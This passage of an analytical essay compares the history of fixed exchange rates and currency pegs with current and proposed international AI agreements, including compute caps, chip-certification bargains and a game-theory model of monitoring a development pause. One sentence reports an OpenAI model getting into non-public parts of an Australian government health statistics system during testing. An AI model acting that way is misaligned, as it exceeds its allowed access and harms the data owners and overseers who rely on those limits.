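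Italy's experience suggests that investors considered a government's policies as well as its formal promise. Italy's government paid over 2 percentage points more than France to borrow during its first suspension, from 1866 to 1883, and almost no extra while it was on gold. The gap reopened after Italy suspended again in 1894. But the government then held down money growth and often ran budget surpluses, and after 1902 the gap shrank to about half a point, although Italy had not returned to gold.

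The gold standard that governments rebuilt in the 1920s lacked much of this support. Britain returned at its pre-war rate in 1925, which required painful deflation, but France returned in 1928 at a small fraction of its pre-war rate. Lenders could no longer assume that a suspension would end with a return to the old rate. Bordo and Schwartz argue that governments could not use the escape clause, because investors would take any suspension as a permanent exit and move their money abroad.

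Many more workers could also vote than before the war, which made it harder for governments to put the gold price ahead of employment. France and the United States accumulated gold without letting it increase their money supplies, which forced other countries to cut prices and wages further. As Kindleberger argued, no country was both able and willing to lead. Britain left gold in September 1931, and the other core countries had all suspended gold convertibility or devalued by 1936.

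Bretton Woods kept the idea of an escape clause but removed the duty to return to the old parity. The clause required a "fundamental disequilibrium", an undefined term that governments also stretched over time to cover the results of their own inflation.

### Currency boards and the euro

Some governments have tried to make a peg more believable by giving up the power to break it. According to *Exchange Rate Regimes* (Fischer, 2001), 45 of the IMF's 182 members had either a currency board or no currency of their own at the end of 1999. Under a currency board, the authorities may issue local money only in exchange for foreign currency at the fixed rate.

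Hong Kong adopted a currency board in October 1983, after uncertainty about its future under China caused a run on its dollar. When people exchange Hong Kong dollars for US dollars, the authorities withdraw the local money from circulation. Money becomes scarcer, and interest rates rise until selling Hong Kong dollars is no longer profitable. An ordinary central bank could put the money back to protect borrowers from the higher rates.

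That discipline hurt the economy. During the Asian financial crisis, the overnight interest rate for banks briefly reached nearly 300% a year in October 1997. Output fell by about 6% in 1998. Because the exchange rate could not fall, prices and wages fell instead, and the decline in consumer prices lasted more than five years. Unemployment passed 8% in 2003. The authorities also went beyond the rule in August 1998, when they bought about $15 billion of local shares to defeat traders who were betting against both the currency and the stock market.

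Argentina passed a law in 1991 that tied its currency to the US dollar, at a rate that became one peso to the dollar. Inflation fell from over 2,000% in 1990 to about 4% in 1994. But Argentina traded much more with Brazil and Europe than with the United States. When the dollar rose in the late 1990s and Brazil devalued in January 1999, Argentine goods became too expensive. The country was already in a recession, and its government had large debts in dollars.

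The currency board backed Argentina's cash but not the much larger sums in bank accounts. As depositors withdrew their money in 2001, the government limited them to 250 pesos a week in cash. It stopped paying much of its debt in December and ended the peg in January 2002. Output fell by about 11% that year, unemployment exceeded 20%, and the peso lost over two-thirds of its value within six months. Ending the peg was ruinous because so many loans and savings were in dollars. That danger had been part of the peg's appeal in 1991, since it made the government seem unlikely to break its promise.

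Eleven countries went further in January 1999 by adopting the euro. Traders could no longer force the Bank of Italy to spend its reserves by selling lire for marks. The euro now has 21 members, and none has left.

Pressure moved to government bonds and bank deposits instead. Greek output fell by about a quarter after 2008, and unemployment passed 27% in 2013. With its own currency, Greece could have devalued to make its exports cheaper. In 2015 the government closed the banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Leaving the euro would have required a new currency, and depositors would have rushed to empty their accounts before the government converted them. The other members lent Greece more than €200 billion to keep it in the euro.

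Hong Kong and Argentina had similar currency boards, but Hong Kong's peg survived and Argentina's collapsed, so a currency board is not enough on its own. Hong Kong entered its crisis with almost no public debt and reserves worth several times the cash in circulation. The euro has kept its members better than currency boards have, but those members also share a central bank that can create their currency.

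### What outlived the parities

The IMF's original task was to oversee fixed exchange rates. It might have become unnecessary once the main currencies floated, particularly after its members failed to agree on a new system. Instead, they amended its Articles so that, from 1978, each member could choose any exchange-rate arrangement except a peg to gold. The Fund also took on the duty of regularly reviewing members' economic policies, known as surveillance.

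The IMF also kept lending. Britain borrowed $3.9 billion in 1976, four years after floating the pound, and many Latin American governments turned to the Fund after Mexico's debt crisis of 1982. In 2010 it lent to Greece, which no longer had its own exchange rate. The members' quotas and the Fund's expert staff remained useful without the fixed rates.

Swap lines have also survived. In a swap, two central banks exchange their currencies and agree to reverse the exchange later at the same rate. The Federal Reserve began building a network of these lines in 1962 to protect the dollar and the American gold stock. The lines grew from $900 million to $11.2 billion by August 1971, but this did not save the fixed exchange rates.

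The swap lines later fell out of use, and the Federal Reserve let most of them lapse in 1998. It revived them in December 2007, when European banks ran short of dollars, and a year later foreign central banks were borrowing more than $580 billion. Since 2013 it has had permanent lines with five other central banks. Today they are meant to keep dollar lending going in a panic, whatever the exchange rate.

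Like the IMF, the Federal Reserve's swap lines have survived without requiring the United States to restrain its own policy. The Fed decides which central banks receive one.

### Which features have evidence behind them?

Low inflation has the most consistent statistical support as an explanation for why pegs last. In Bleaney and Tian's comparison across countries, each extra percentage point of inflation raised the chance of a parity change the following year by about 0.4 percentage points, for inflation up to roughly 20%. The effect was smaller but still present when they compared each country with itself. Wälti also linked higher inflation to exits from pegs in most versions of the analysis.

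Among countries that stayed pegged from one year to the next, the yearly chance of a parity change fell from 10.9% in 1980–1999 to 4.5% in 2000–2016. Bleaney and Tian attribute this to lower inflation worldwide. Their model also includes an unexplained downward trend, which by a rough calculation could account for two-fifths of the fall. The data end before the global inflation of 2021 to 2023.

Wälti also found fewer exits from fixed rates in countries that traded more relative to the size of their economies, and in those with stronger trade and income balances with the rest of the world. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Exchange Rates and Floating Exchange Rates* gives a likely reason, which is that a country closely tied to its neighbours and subject to the same economic shocks gains little from setting its own interest rate. This describes Denmark's relationship with the euro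 area far better than Argentina's with the United States.

Some statistical evidence also links politics to how long pegs last. Klein and Marion (1994), in *Explaining the Duration of Exchange-Rate Pegs*, studied Jamaica and sixteen Latin American countries from 1957 to 1991 and found that changes of government affected the likelihood of a devaluation. Wälti found no clear effect from capital controls or from the growth of reserves. Reserves may still help, because a government may build them up when it expects trouble, which would hide their benefit in the data.

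The evidence for the wartime escape clause, the currency board and the common currency comes only from individual cases. Governments chose these arrangements, and the choice may reflect how much they were willing to sacrifice to keep their exchange rates fixed. There are also too few similar countries without these arrangements to compare. The cases do show how each one can work, and Argentina shows how a currency board can fail.

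It is even harder to separate the effects of a peg's age and a country's reputation from those of the country's underlying strength. The core gold-standard countries were rich and politically stable, or powerful enough to borrow when others could not. Luck can also be mistaken for good design. Eichengreen estimated from British data that supply shocks, such as sudden changes in production costs, were only half as large between 1959 and 1970 as under the classical gold standard. Bretton Woods in this period therefore had smaller supply shocks to withstand, yet it lasted only twelve years.

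## What AI agreements exist or are proposed, and how like a fixed exchange rate are they?

No international agreement in force in December 2026 limits how capable an AI system a country may build or how much compute it may use. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks and to warn each other of serious incidents, and six American companies have signed voluntary promises about safety controls. None of these commitments includes anything like a fixed exchange rate. Researchers have proposed much stronger agreements, one of which would set a number that states would have to defend much as they once defended the gold price of $35 an ounce.

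### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls them the first such dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met their Chinese counterparts on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 24 September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold the talks regularly and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" in a fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

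The two governments use different names for the subject. The White House said they had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, but the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still says "AI". According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said by 17 November who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should follow a warning. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The IMF's Articles also left their key term, "fundamental disequilibrium", undefined, but they did set percentages and a 72-hour deadline.

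It is unclear whether the November round took place. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The day after the meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but mentions neither a military agreement nor a round of the dialogue. Five days after the meeting, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*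 (2026) still described the next dialogue as planned for November.

The only specific result reported from Shenzhen is therefore the statement on military decisions, and it rests on the American account. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. The new statement is broader than the one Xi and President Joe Biden made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit the size of the systems either country can build. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

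All this is closer to the guarded contacts between the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England in early 1961 than to the Gold Pool that followed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, expects AI cooperation to start similarly small, with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

### Multilateral bodies

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel reports on evidence and has no power to make rules. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty would bind those who ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cover national defence.

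The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a multilateral arrangement with binding duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers that don't comply. The rules apply to any company, including American and Chinese ones, that offers such a model in the EU's 27 countries. A company that meets these requirements may still train as large a model as it likes.

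### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. They promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The promises are so far voluntary, though the White House was considering turning them into regulation.

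A company could keep all these promises while training the largest model in history. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once went further by committing in its safety policy to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. It withdrew those unilateral commitments in February 2026.

Seven months later, in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown anyway, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development that month.

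Anthropic's position now resembles that of a government that lets its currency float but intervenes when it sees fit. Such a government can act prudently for years, but no one else can plan on it because the government has not said what it will do or for how long. The old commitment was weak for a different reason. No competitor had promised anything in return, so Anthropic would have borne the whole burden of keeping it.

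### A cap on training

The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Superintelligence means AI smarter than humans at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), four MIRI researchers propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades.

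Members would ban new training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with far more operations than the new limit.

To enforce the cap, members would find the AI chips already in their territory, track new ones from the factory, and move large groups into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

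By a rough calculation, 16 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days but need almost five years to reach 10²⁴. One hidden cluster of this size, which the chip limit permits, could therefore carry out a run that should have been monitored, but it could hardly break the cap. Ten such clusters could break it in six months if their owner managed to link them efficiently. Enforcing the cap therefore depends on inspectors noticing fairly small collections of chips, worth some $5 million in all, which is much harder than noticing a giant data centre.

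Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better algorithms could make AI more capable without more compute. Inspectors would check that approved runs used only permitted methods. Governments would watch for banned research through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would exempt safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

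These restrictions would protect the cap as capital controls protected the exchange-rate pegs agreed in 1944. Traders found ways around capital controls, and new ideas are even easier to move than money because they do not pass through banks.

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an executive council, to which they could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The coalition would therefore put pressure on outsiders too, beginning with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could disrupt a project themselves.

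A member that left would presumably face those measures too. That is far harsher than the treatment of departures under Bretton Woods, when Germany could float the mark in May 1971 and remain a respected member of the IMF. A severe penalty should discourage states from leaving, but it could also discourage them from joining. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist and suggest building up to the agreement in stages.

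### Chips in exchange for regulation

Belfield proposes a bargain based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear power. An International AI Agency would certify countries that properly regulate their frontier developers, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips.

A member would promise to supervise its developers and would require them to assess the risks before a large training run, protect their models from theft, report on their data centres and submit to tests before release. The proposal includes no cap. A registry would give every advanced chip an identity, and auditors would later trace chips between owners and make random checks. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in a joint project with companies,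 and seek agreements with adversaries once the project was established.

Belfield thinks the supply of chips is easier to control than that of nuclear equipment. Each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps of chip production have far fewer.

Cutting off chips, like cutting off IMF loans, is a weaker sanction the less a member needs them. When the Fund cut France off in 1948, the penalty did little harm because France had American aid. A domestic chip industry could protect China in the same way. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it may buy, because it was trying to develop its own, though he judged China to be "probably many years behind". If he is right, the offer of chips is still attractive, but it will become less so with each year of Chinese progress.

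Belfield's bargain is closer to the IMF without fixed exchange rates than to a peg, since it would give members something useful and set conditions for it. The IMF was the part of the Bretton Woods system that lasted, which is mildly encouraging, but it survived by demanding little of its strongest member. Belfield's agreement would similarly demand the most from countries that import chips.

### A parity and a compute cap compared

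People who invoke Bretton Woods as a model for new technology tend to think of its founding. In 2020, for example, Rohinton Medhora and Taylor Owen called for a "digital Bretton Woods", meaning a conference like that of 1944, where governments would write common rules. The years from 1961 to 1973 are better evidence of what happens to such rules under strain.

Belfield and Scher and colleagues take their own precedents mainly from arms control. The comparison in this table is an inference from the monetary record and the text of the proposals:

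| | Fixed exchange rates | A compute cap like that of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | Keep the currency close to its parity; for the United States, exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce | Keep every developer in the country below the cap, and let other members check |
| The quantity fixed | A price, which markets can push up or down | An amount of compute, which developers have reasons to push up |
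| What members spend to defend it | Reserves, and jobs lost to high interest rates | The models they could have built, and some secrecy about their data centres |
| Who gains from its fall | Speculators, and exporters in a country that devalues | Whoever takes the lead, at least at first |
| Who must restrain itself most | The United States, because its inflation spread to the others | The United States and China, because they are furthest ahead |

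A compute cap is most like a fixed exchange rate in what members give up. They would forgo benefits for as long as the cap lasted, much as Britain lost jobs to high interest rates in 1992. A cap has no stock of gold that runs down as members defend it, so no one could calculate when they would have to abandon it. As with the pound, that would depend on how much a government was willing to bear, and an election or a recession could make it willing to bear less.

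A compute cap has two advantages over a fixed exchange rate. Bretton Woods had one fewer exchange rate than it had members, which left the United States without a rate of its own to defend, whereas the same compute limit can apply to every member. Governments also have more power over those who would break a cap. The British government could not order traders all over the world to stop selling pounds, but Belfield expects frontier AI to involve only five to ten very large companies, and each of them answers to a government that could join the agreement.

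### A public price and a private training run

The Gold Pool's members kept their sales secret, and France kept its withdrawal secret for five months, but everyone could see the price of gold in London. If the Pool had stopped selling, that price would have passed $35.20 within hours.

No market shows how much compute a laboratory is using. A developer that trains a model in breach of an agreement can hide both the breach and the model by not releasing it. Outsiders often depend on the developer even for news of accidents. For example, EconoTimes relied on OpenAI for its report that one of the company's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics system during internal training and testing in June 2026.

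Secrecy could let a member of an agreement cheat for months before anyone responded. It could also leave a member that was keeping the rules unable to prove it, so that rumours could do as much damage to the agreement as a real violation. Denmark doesn't have this problem, because anybody can look up the krone's exchange rate. A compute cap would need inspectors to produce the kind of information that a currency market provides automatically, and members would have to believe what the inspectors told them.

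### What a suspension could not restore

Governments can break a peg and later restore it. Britain stopped converting its currency into gold in 1797 and went back to the old price in 1821. Even the Smithsonian agreement, which failed, set new fixed rates four months after Nixon had suspended the old ones.

Members of an AI agreement could likewise suspend a cap of 10²⁴ operations and later restore it, but this would not undo any training done in the meantime. During a four-month suspension, a developer with 25,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap, and the resulting model would still exist after the cap was restored. A government could order the owner to delete the model, but its files can be copied, and other members would have trouble confirming that no copy was left. The researchers would also remember how they had made it.

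This weakens the case for copying the gold standard's wartime escape clause, in which the duty to return to the old price compensated lenders for their losses. If a cap on training were suspended, the member that trained the most would permanently keep its advantage, even after the cap returned. An escape clause for AI could perhaps instead allow delayed inspections or a temporary increase in the use of existing models.

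### Rivals and speculators

The traders who sold pounds in September 1992 wanted a profit, and most would have bought pounds just as readily if that had paid better. The Greek central bank took advantage of the same motive in 1994, when it defeated an attack on the drachma by making speculation expensive.

A state that breaks a compute cap wants more powerful AI, partly because its rival would not have it. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News. A fine or a tariff might not outweigh that advantage. A single large state could also break an AI agreement by itself, whereas a lone trader can rarely break a currency peg.

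On the other hand, a fall in the pound made speculators richer and did them no harm, while uncontrolled AI could harm the state that built it as much as its rivals. Analysts who spoke to ABC News described this as a shared threat to the United States and China, though they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is and doubted that the two countries would cooperate substantially any time soon.

That disagreement can decide whether a government complies. Suppose a government thinks a catastrophe would harm it 20 times as much as leading in AI would benefit it. It would gain by breaking the cap only if it believed that doing so raised the chance of catastrophe by less than 5 percentage points. Two governments that both put the added risk at 10 points would each have a reason to comply even without inspectors. If one of them put it at 1 point, that government would want to break the agreement,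 and the other would have reason to suspect this. The currency speculators of 1967 and 1992 did not have to weigh their profits against a risk of catastrophe.

The estimate also depends on what each government expects the other to do. If a rival is going to race anyway, one country's restraint removes less of the danger, so a government that would have kept a mutual promise may race too.

### When a promise should end

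The collapse of the parities did less harm than many officials feared. Currencies floated, trade continued and the IMF found other work. Leaving the ERM let Britain cut interest rates during a recession. Some pegs lasted too long. Argentina's would probably have done less damage if the government had ended it before so many people borrowed in dollars.

A compute cap could also outlast its usefulness, and then how long it lasted would be a poor measure of its success. If researchers learned to make advanced AI safe, or if the danger proved smaller than they had feared, each further year of the cap would deprive people of medicines and other benefits.

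But the alternative to a cap may be worse than floating exchange rates. Without a cap, states and companies compete under their own laws and voluntary promises, as they do now. Someone who finds that tolerable can accept the risk that an agreement will fail, but Scher and colleagues do not find it tolerable. A failed agreement might also leave the world worse off than before if members had accumulated chips while it lasted.

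Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the restrictions. These include a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The founders of Bretton Woods, by contrast, wrote rules for changing a parity but none for giving up parities altogether. The amendment that allowed members to float their currencies took effect in 1978, five years after the main currencies had begun floating.

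## Could an AI agreement suffer a run?

A run is a rush to leave an arrangement because each party fears being the last to leave. Holders of dollars had a reason to run once American gold could no longer cover every claim. Members of an agreement to limit AI could instead run short of time to notice and respond if one of them secretly resumed development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how this time could shrink during a pause until two countries would no longer agree to continue pausing.

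Gan calculates when that would happen in an invented example, much as Krugman's successors calculated the date of an attack on a currency. Speculators attack a doomed peg before its reserves run out, and countries might likewise leave a doomed agreement early. Gan's model does not cover that possibility.

### How a pause uses up time

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their most capable AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

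catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ.

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. If δ is 13.2% and u is 3.9, catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lead.

In the full model, the follower's research speeds up because the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. Compute doubles every six months, which doubles each country's research capacity every year. The later a secret advance begins, the more chips the follower has and the sooner it closes the same gap. Catching up takes 12 months if the advance begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins a year later and 5.7 months if it begins after two years. Anyone comparing the two countries' best models would see no change. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, the catch-up time would stop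 falling.

### The four outcomes

Each country can pause or advance. The table gives the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan builds these numbers from a few assumptions. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they split evenly unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are therefore:

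- both pause: 0.9 × 3 – 0.2 = 2.5
- a successful breakout: 0.8 × 5 – 0.8 = 3.2
- both race: 0.6 × 3 – 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 – 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

### How much monitoring is enough?

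Monitoring can change the result. Suppose monitors detect a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month, and the other country has w months in which it can still respond. The chance that the advance goes undetected for that long is e^(–mw). If monitors find it in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. The threat to resume is believable because the other country would get only 0.6 by waiting.

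A country will comply if a breakout offers no more than the 2.5 it gets from cooperating:

chance of success × 3.2 + chance of failure × 1.0 ≤ 2.5.

This holds when the chance of success is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. Monitoring must therefore satisfy

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w.

Cost sets an upper limit. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring costs it 27 × m. Neither will pay for more than

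m = 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month.

The two limits meet when w is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than the agreement is worth:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
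|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24, both countries would rather have the race, which pays 1.0.

This deterrence is weak because it means only that a country would not gain, on average, from attempting a breakout. At the minimum level of monitoring, an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. More monitoring would lower that chance, but the countries cannot afford much more. By the same formula, even if they spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout at the start would still have a 51% chance of success.

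On the other hand, a successful breakout may achieve little, because it means only that the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier. In Gan's simulation, a follower that advances from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out a 36-month pause. But the leader then resumes and is still first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The time a breakout takes matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it before its rival recovered.

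### What moves the date

Gan varies the example one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month when cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Resuming development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader, with no diffusion | never |
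| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Leader expects 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

With cheaper monitoring, cooperation in the example lasts through at least month 31.8. The example can't measure cooperation after that, because a breakout started later couldn't succeed before the pause was scheduled to end.

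Matched safety research makes cooperation less dangerous. In the example, the risk of catastrophe while both countries pause falls from 10% to 6.8%, so each gains more by complying and will pay more for monitoring. The research does not change the catch-up time.

Closely matched rivals have less time to respond to a breakout. A follower with the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months, even if it starts six months behind and learns nothing from the leader. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Letting China close the gap might persuade it to join, but would leave both countries with less warning of a breakout. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has the same problem because it would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up to the frontier. Its proposed pause lasts five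 years, about three times as long as cooperation survives in Gan's main example.

The plan also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat that Gan's payoffs leave out. In the model, a country caught breaking out merely ends up in the race it would have faced anyway. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) argues that punishment should exceed the defector's gain. If a country caught breaking out received a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, Gan's formula would require a response window of only 4.4 months, and cooperation could last until about month 30. But the other country would have to be willing to punish it, which might mean attacking a nuclear power's data centres.

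These dates are not forecasts. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. Several technical inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say their ideas came from "the better part of a week" of brainstorming.

Gan's own check shows that the results depend heavily on the inputs. The payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the simulation behind the catch-up times gives 80%. With the simulation's risks in the payoffs, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that neither country would believe the other's threat to resume it. In a milder scenario, where unpaced development by the leader alone carries a 25% risk, cooperation lasts for 0.1 months. In every variant that starts with time to respond,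 growing compute reduces that time, so the direction of the effect is much more reliable than the date.

### Why both might race anyway

Monitoring makes mutual restraint possible, but a race can still happen. A country that expects its rival to advance gets 1.0 by advancing too. If it pauses instead, it gets 1.0 if monitors find the rival's breakout in time and 0.6 if they don't. Racing is therefore the better response to racing, however good the monitoring. Like the game with two currency traders, this one now has two possible outcomes, mutual restraint and a race.

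*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) claims that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, but in Gan's model restraint is rational only for a state that expects the other to comply. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) states this condition explicitly and proposes making cheating so easy to detect and so harmful to the cheater that each side can rely on the other without trusting it.

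Gan's payoffs also indicate how much doubt an agreement could withstand. The following figures are an inference from the model, not a result Gan reports. Suppose both countries have already paid for the most monitoring they would accept, 0.0556 findings a month. At the start of the pause, if the leader is complying, the follower gets 2.5 by complying and 2.13 on average by breaking out, so complying gains it 0.37. If the leader is secretly advancing, complying costs the follower 0.21. It does best to comply as long as it puts the chance of a secret advance below

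0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.21) = 64%.

By month 12 the limit is 40%, and by month 18 it is 8%. A rumour too weak to end the agreement at month 12 might therefore end it at month 18 without being any more convincing, even if both countries had kept every promise. The European currency pegs of 1992 became vulnerable in a similar way, as traders noticed that governments were growing less willing to defend them.

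With only the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, the follower has no such margin. If the leader complies, the follower does equally well by complying or breaking out, so any doubt that the leader will comply makes breaking out the better choice.

### Would the parties wait for month 18.9?

The speculators in the first-generation example attacked six months before the reserves would have run out, because they could foresee the depletion. The countries in Gan's model do not look ahead in this way, because Gan solves the model separately for each review date and states that it does not cover repeated renewals.

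Cooperation is worth 2.5 only if the pause runs to its end. In the main example, the pause is supposed to last 36 months, but neither country would agree to continue after month 18.9. If both can foresee this, cooperation in month 12 is worth less than 2.5, because a race will follow.

Even a small reduction in the value of cooperation has a large effect. If expecting the race lowers that value from 2.5 to 2.4 and the other payoffs stay the same, the response window required by Gan's formula rises from 6.89 to 8.72 months. The last possible date moves from month 18.9 to between months 11 and 12. Both countries can also foresee the new date, which lowers the value of cooperating before it, so the date moves again. If the value falls to 2.25, the required window is 12.2 months, and the agreement cannot start.

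This early unravelling is an inference from Krugman's reasoning, and Gan's results do not directly support it. There are also reasons to doubt that an AI agreement would unravel so completely.

A trader who buys dollars just before a peg breaks profits almost at once, but a country that breaks out of an agreement a month early gains only a month's lead and gives up a month of relative safety. Even if the pause ends in a race, the safety research done during it makes that race less dangerous. Two governments can also discuss a coming deadline and schedule an orderly restart, whereas in 1967 nobody could ask all the buyers of gold to wait. Gan recommends considering an earlier restart, or a rule that requires faster detection as the pause goes on.

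Gan adds that repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, because a country that cheats today risks losing later agreements. But this deterrent weakens as a known final date approaches.

Whether an AI agreement could suffer a run depends heavily on whether a head start lasts. If inspectors could erase secret progress at each review, a country would have no reason to leave early just because the agreement was going to fail later. But a secretly trained model and the knowledge of how to build it would probably survive a review.

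To test this, a model would have to carry each country's chips, capabilities and safety knowledge from one review to the next. It would calculate the value of complying today from what both countries expect to happen at later reviews. It would also let the countries choose how many chips to buy, prepare in secret without breaking out, and misjudge how long they have to respond. Krugman's logic would apply if the countries stopped complying well before the date that Gan's method gives, but not if they kept complying until about that date.

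### Who would be the speculators?

The countries in the agreement could play this part themselves by keeping chips idle and research teams together. These preparations are hard to interpret because a country also needs them to respond to another country's breakout. In Gan's example, taking one month to resume development shortens the agreement by about four months, so a member that dispersed its researchers to show good faith would weaken the agreement. But if it kept them together with idle chips available, a rival could reasonably suspect that it was preparing a breakout.

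A similar readiness appears in proposals for companies. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends pauses in which a company moves its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if others do not follow. This makes a pause less risky for the company that goes first, but it also means the company could restart quickly.

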